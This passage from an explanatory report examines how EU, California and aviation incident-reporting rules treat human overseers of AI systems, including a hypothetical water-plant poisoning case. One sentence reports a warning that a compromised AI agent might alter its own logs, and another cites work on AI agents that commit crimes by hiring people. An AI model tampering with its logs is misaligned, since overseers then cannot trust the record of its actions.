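| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | Set by each country, with a separate rule for the EU's AI Office | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
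| Whistleblower protection | EU directive of 2019 | Special rules for safety staff | General state law |
| Protection for reporting one's own error | None | None | None |
| In effect | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European Union's incident reporting duty formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, providers have no legally high-risk systems to report on, and the law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their designs change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply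 by August 2030. The Commission's final guidance on reporting was due in August 2025 but had still not appeared in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

Clinicians will encounter the new reporting system less often than other people who oversee AI. If the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. A patient's death would instead fall under the existing reporting rules for medical devices.

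The European definition also leaves out near misses. If an engineer cancels an AI agent's order seconds before it shuts down a power line, the AI Act does not require anyone to report the event, even though a report would be useful. California's rule on deception, by contrast, covers some events in which nobody has been hurt yet. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses involving AI. In aviation, legal protection for reporters works best for near misses.

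### Exposing an employer and admitting a mistake

The AI Act's penalties apply to "operators", a word the Act uses for organisations such as providers and deployers. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, so an employee is not one. A hospital nurse therefore could not be fined under the Act for approving a chatbot's bad advice, but a doctor with her own practice possibly could. Both would still be subject to ordinary criminal law.

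Failing to report can be expensive for a company. Each country sets its own penalty, because the Act's main list of fines, which reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, does not cover the provider's duty to report. The exception is systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, which include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these, the amending regulation allows fines of up to the same amounts for any breach of the Act, as well as daily penalties to force a company to answer questions completely.

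Whistleblower protection differs from protection for someone who admits an error. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who tell the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, had recommended such protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. These protections help employees who want to expose a company, and are designed for cases where the company is the one with something to hide.

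Many reports would combine an admission with a complaint. An engineer might write to her manager, "I approved the agent's request without reading it, and nobody has ever trained us." The complaint may describe a breach of the deployer's duty to train overseers, so the EU directive would probably stop her employer from punishing her for raising it. Her employer could still discipline her for the carelessness she admits, and neither the directive nor the AI Act would stop a prosecutor from using the whole message. A cautious engineer would report only the lack of training, and investigators would not learn how she came to approve the request.

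The confidentiality rules mostly protect companies as well. Article 78 of the AI Act lists interests that authorities must protect, including trade secrets and the conduct of criminal proceedings. The list does not mention the people a report describes, though data protection law gives them some privacy. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists but not from prosecutors. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure the company that files the report, but it does not prevent the report from being used against the engineer whose error it explains.

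The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) also lists accountability as an aim of the European reporting system, alongside early detection, quick action and public trust. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft guidance extends accountability "to a degree" to users. "Users" probably means deployers, because the Act's first draft called them that, but an overseer who reads it may not know this.

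### Whether logs can replace the overseer's account

A company could argue that it does not need the overseer's account, because AI systems record what they do. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and companies to retain them for at least six months. Unlike a person's account, logs are not distorted by forgetting or by a wish to protect a friend. In the Tempe case, the tablet's log and the streaming records showed that Rafaela Vasquez's statements to investigators about her phones were inaccurate.

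Companies still rely on people to notice problems that automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Cloud services are among the most closely monitored AI products, so monitors may miss even more in a hospital or a town hall. But the figure covers all reports by people, presumably including complaints about a service that had stopped working, so it doesn't show that many people were admitting their own errors.

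Logs also have gaps. The AI Act does not specify which details of an agent's work a log must contain, such as the tools it used or the tasks it passed to another agent. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to recognise an attack that builds up slowly, and that a compromised agent might alter its own logs. Some logs record only that a user clicked on a certain part of a web page, so an investigator has to work out that the click meant "approve".

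Even a perfect log would not record what the overseer was thinking. It might show that she approved a request after four seconds, but not whether she had recognised a routine change, misread a number or stopped reading requests weeks earlier. Each explanation calls for a different fix. In the model of the choice to report, a log raises q, the chance of discovery, to nearly 100% for the approval itself but leaves it near zero for the reason. Better logging will therefore make errors harder to hide without making people more willing to explain them.

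Incident reporting usually benefits from more than one source of information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. Staff of the agency's air traffic organisation supplied only 7% of the reports in the database, but they added details to another 7% that others had already filed.

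### Proposals for a better reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine and rail, and derived seven choices that anyone designing such a system must make. The EU's rules and NASA's aviation reporting system differ considerably on these choices.

| Design choice | EU AI Act, serious incidents | NASA's aviation reports |
|---|---|---|
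| Policy goal | Accountability and learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Companies to a regulator | Individuals to a research agency |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights | Safety |
| How close to harm | Harm has happened | Mostly errors and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | The regulator knows the company | NASA removes the reporter's name |
| What happens next | Company investigation, possible regulatory action | Safety alerts and published studies |

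Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. People who expect a fine will not volunteer information to the agency that imposes it. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning, modelled on the FAA's, and another that lets members of the public trigger audits. American pilots and controllers already have this separation through NASA, but AI overseers have no comparable place to report. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, so nurses and software engineers might need separate channels too.

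*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining mandatory reporting of certain incidents by companies, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and reports from the public and journalists. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents. An overseer would probably use the voluntary channel, which could cover near misses that the law does not require companies to report. Voluntary reporting alone would not be enough, since Dixon and Frase found that healthcare's reliance on it produced incomplete data that was hard to compare. Overseers would also need a promise about how prosecutors and employers could use their reports.

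*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) supports the case for an independent investigator. It analyses 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news stories. These reports seldom contain enough detail for engineers to learn from. The paper contrasts them with a 2022 study that identified 24 sources of risk in the Tempe crash. That study was possible because investigators had published what happened inside the company as well as inside the car. Companies rarely volunteer as much. Since the database began recording public responses from developers and deployers, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. The database is not a representative sample, but it gives little reason to expect companies to explain their failures without a legal duty.

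Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's aviation regulation, 376/2014, as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. They suggest that a similar approach could support the AI Act's reporting duty. In Denmark, reports rose after parliament made them both compulsory and protected, which supports the first claim.

To copy the aviation regulation's just culture protections into AI law, lawmakers would first have to give overseers their own right or duty to report. The aviation rules require individual pilots and controllers to report, and then protect them from their employers. The AI Act puts the duty on companies, so it has no individual reporters to protect. The aviation regulation also leaves national criminal law intact, so engineers in some countries could still face charges.

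The paper recommends that standard reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, so that nobody can identify a company or person from an unusual combination of details. A category such as "human approved action" would be safe to publish, but it would omit the reason for the approval. The paper does allow different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for court cases. NASA's practice of removing names while keeping the story seems better suited to learning about overseers, but it would not hide the identity of an engineer who was the only person on duty.

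### When the Federal Trade Commission asks for records

A regulator with no role in incident reporting may also obtain AI companies' internal accounts of incidents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can order companies to hand over documents and people to testify.

The safety incident documents that companies hand over could include reviews engineers wrote for their colleagues after something went wrong. Engineers may then leave embarrassing details out of later reviews, or lawyers may rewrite them. Companies that keep less detailed records also have less to hand over. This chilling effect is plausible but unproven.

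The FTC can have good reason to ask for a company's internal records, because a company that tells customers its product is safe may be deceiving them if those records show otherwise. Regulators cannot always rely on what a company files. Cruise's first written reports, for example, left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An individual engineer probably has less to fear from the agency than from an employer looking for someone to blame. The agency could encourage candour by asking first for system data and lists of repairs, and seeking an employee's personal account only if those records left an important question open.

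### A hypothetical night at a water plant

In a hypothetical case set in 2028, a European water company uses a newly bought AI agent to control the chemicals at a treatment plant. The provider sells the agent partly to keep disinfectant at a safe level, so it counts as a high-risk system. An engineer on the night shift must approve each change.

One night a faulty sensor reports too much disinfectant, and the agent proposes cutting the dose. The screen shows the proposed setting, but the engineer would have to open another page to see the sensor's history. The agent has sent her about 90 requests a night for months, all of them sensible, and she approves this one after four seconds.

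Over the next week 40 people fall ill, two of them seriously, and doctors suspect food poisoning. The engineer hears about the outbreak, checks the log and tells her manager what she did. She adds that her colleagues rarely open the sensor history either, and that their supervisor has told them to clear requests quickly.

**The AI Act alone.** Once she sends her message, the water company must alert the provider and the regulator, and the provider then has 15 days to report. The Act allows penalties against either company but not against her. Prosecutors could charge her under national criminal law if it punishes ordinary negligence that injures someone. They could also charge the supervisor and, in many countries, the company. They could use her message as evidence against all of them, and her employer could dismiss her.

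The investigators would get the log, the sensor data and her first message. After that, a lawyer would probably advise her to say little. The provider would be investigating its own product and would have an interest in drawing attention to the four seconds instead of the 90 requests.

The law could also become harsher for her. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people to carry out tasks, and proposes strict liability for users where the risks are common knowledge. If lawmakers extended this to employees who approve an agent's actions, prosecutors would not need to prove that she had been careless. Explaining that she was following her supervisor's instructions would then help her only at sentencing.

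Denmark's aviation law would protect a controller who reported an incident within 72 hours, but it excludes accidents. A direct copy of that law for AI would probably treat the poisoning as an accident and give the engineer no protection. Most serious incidents under the AI Act involve harm that has already occurred, so a copied law would seldom protect staff in the cases that companies must report.

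Lawmakers could extend the immunity to harmful events. They would also have to start the 72-hour reporting period when the engineer learned of the problem, because she had no reason to suspect anything until people fell ill. With both changes, neither prosecutors nor her employer could punish her unless she had been grossly negligent. Her supervisor would also need to file a report to gain immunity, and prosecutors could still pursue the company. Investigators would probably hear the whole story, including how the team handled requests. The two people who became seriously ill would have to accept that no court would judge the engineer's conduct.

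Under the Dutch rule, prosecutors could not charge the operator if they knew of the offence only through her report. That protection would probably not last, because a patient could complain to the police once the cause became public. Prosecutors would then apply their general policy, which limits charges to cases of intent or gross negligence. She approved a routine request the way her whole team did, under pressure from a supervisor, which is unlikely to count as either.

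Her report could not be used as evidence against her, but prosecutors could use it against the supervisor and her colleagues. She could therefore describe her own four seconds freely but would have a reason to leave out that everyone else did the same. Her report would then lack the best evidence that the approval process was badly designed, which is that the whole team shared the habit.

| Rule | Could prosecutors charge the engineer? | Could they charge others? | What investigators would probably learn |
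|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act alone | Yes, where ordinary negligence is a crime | Yes | The log, the sensor fault and her first message |
| Danish law, copied as it is | Yes, because people were seriously hurt | Yes | Much the same |
| Danish law, extended to harmful events | Only for gross negligence | Yes, unless they also report in time | Her full account, including the team's habits |
| Dutch rule | Only for intent or gross negligence | Yes, and her report could be evidence | Her own part in full, perhaps less about colleagues |

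If she had been watching a film when the request came in, that might count as gross negligence, and neither the extended immunity nor the Dutch policy would then protect her from a charge. The Dutch rule would still keep her report out of her own trial if reporting was compulsory.

They would also change if an alarm had stopped the water before it left the plant. Nobody would have fallen ill, so the AI Act would not require a report. Danish immunity would cover her without any extension, and the Dutch would not charge her based on her report alone. She could safely tell investigators about the sensor, the 90 requests and the supervisor's instructions before anyone was hurt, but the AI Act gives her no one to tell except her employer.
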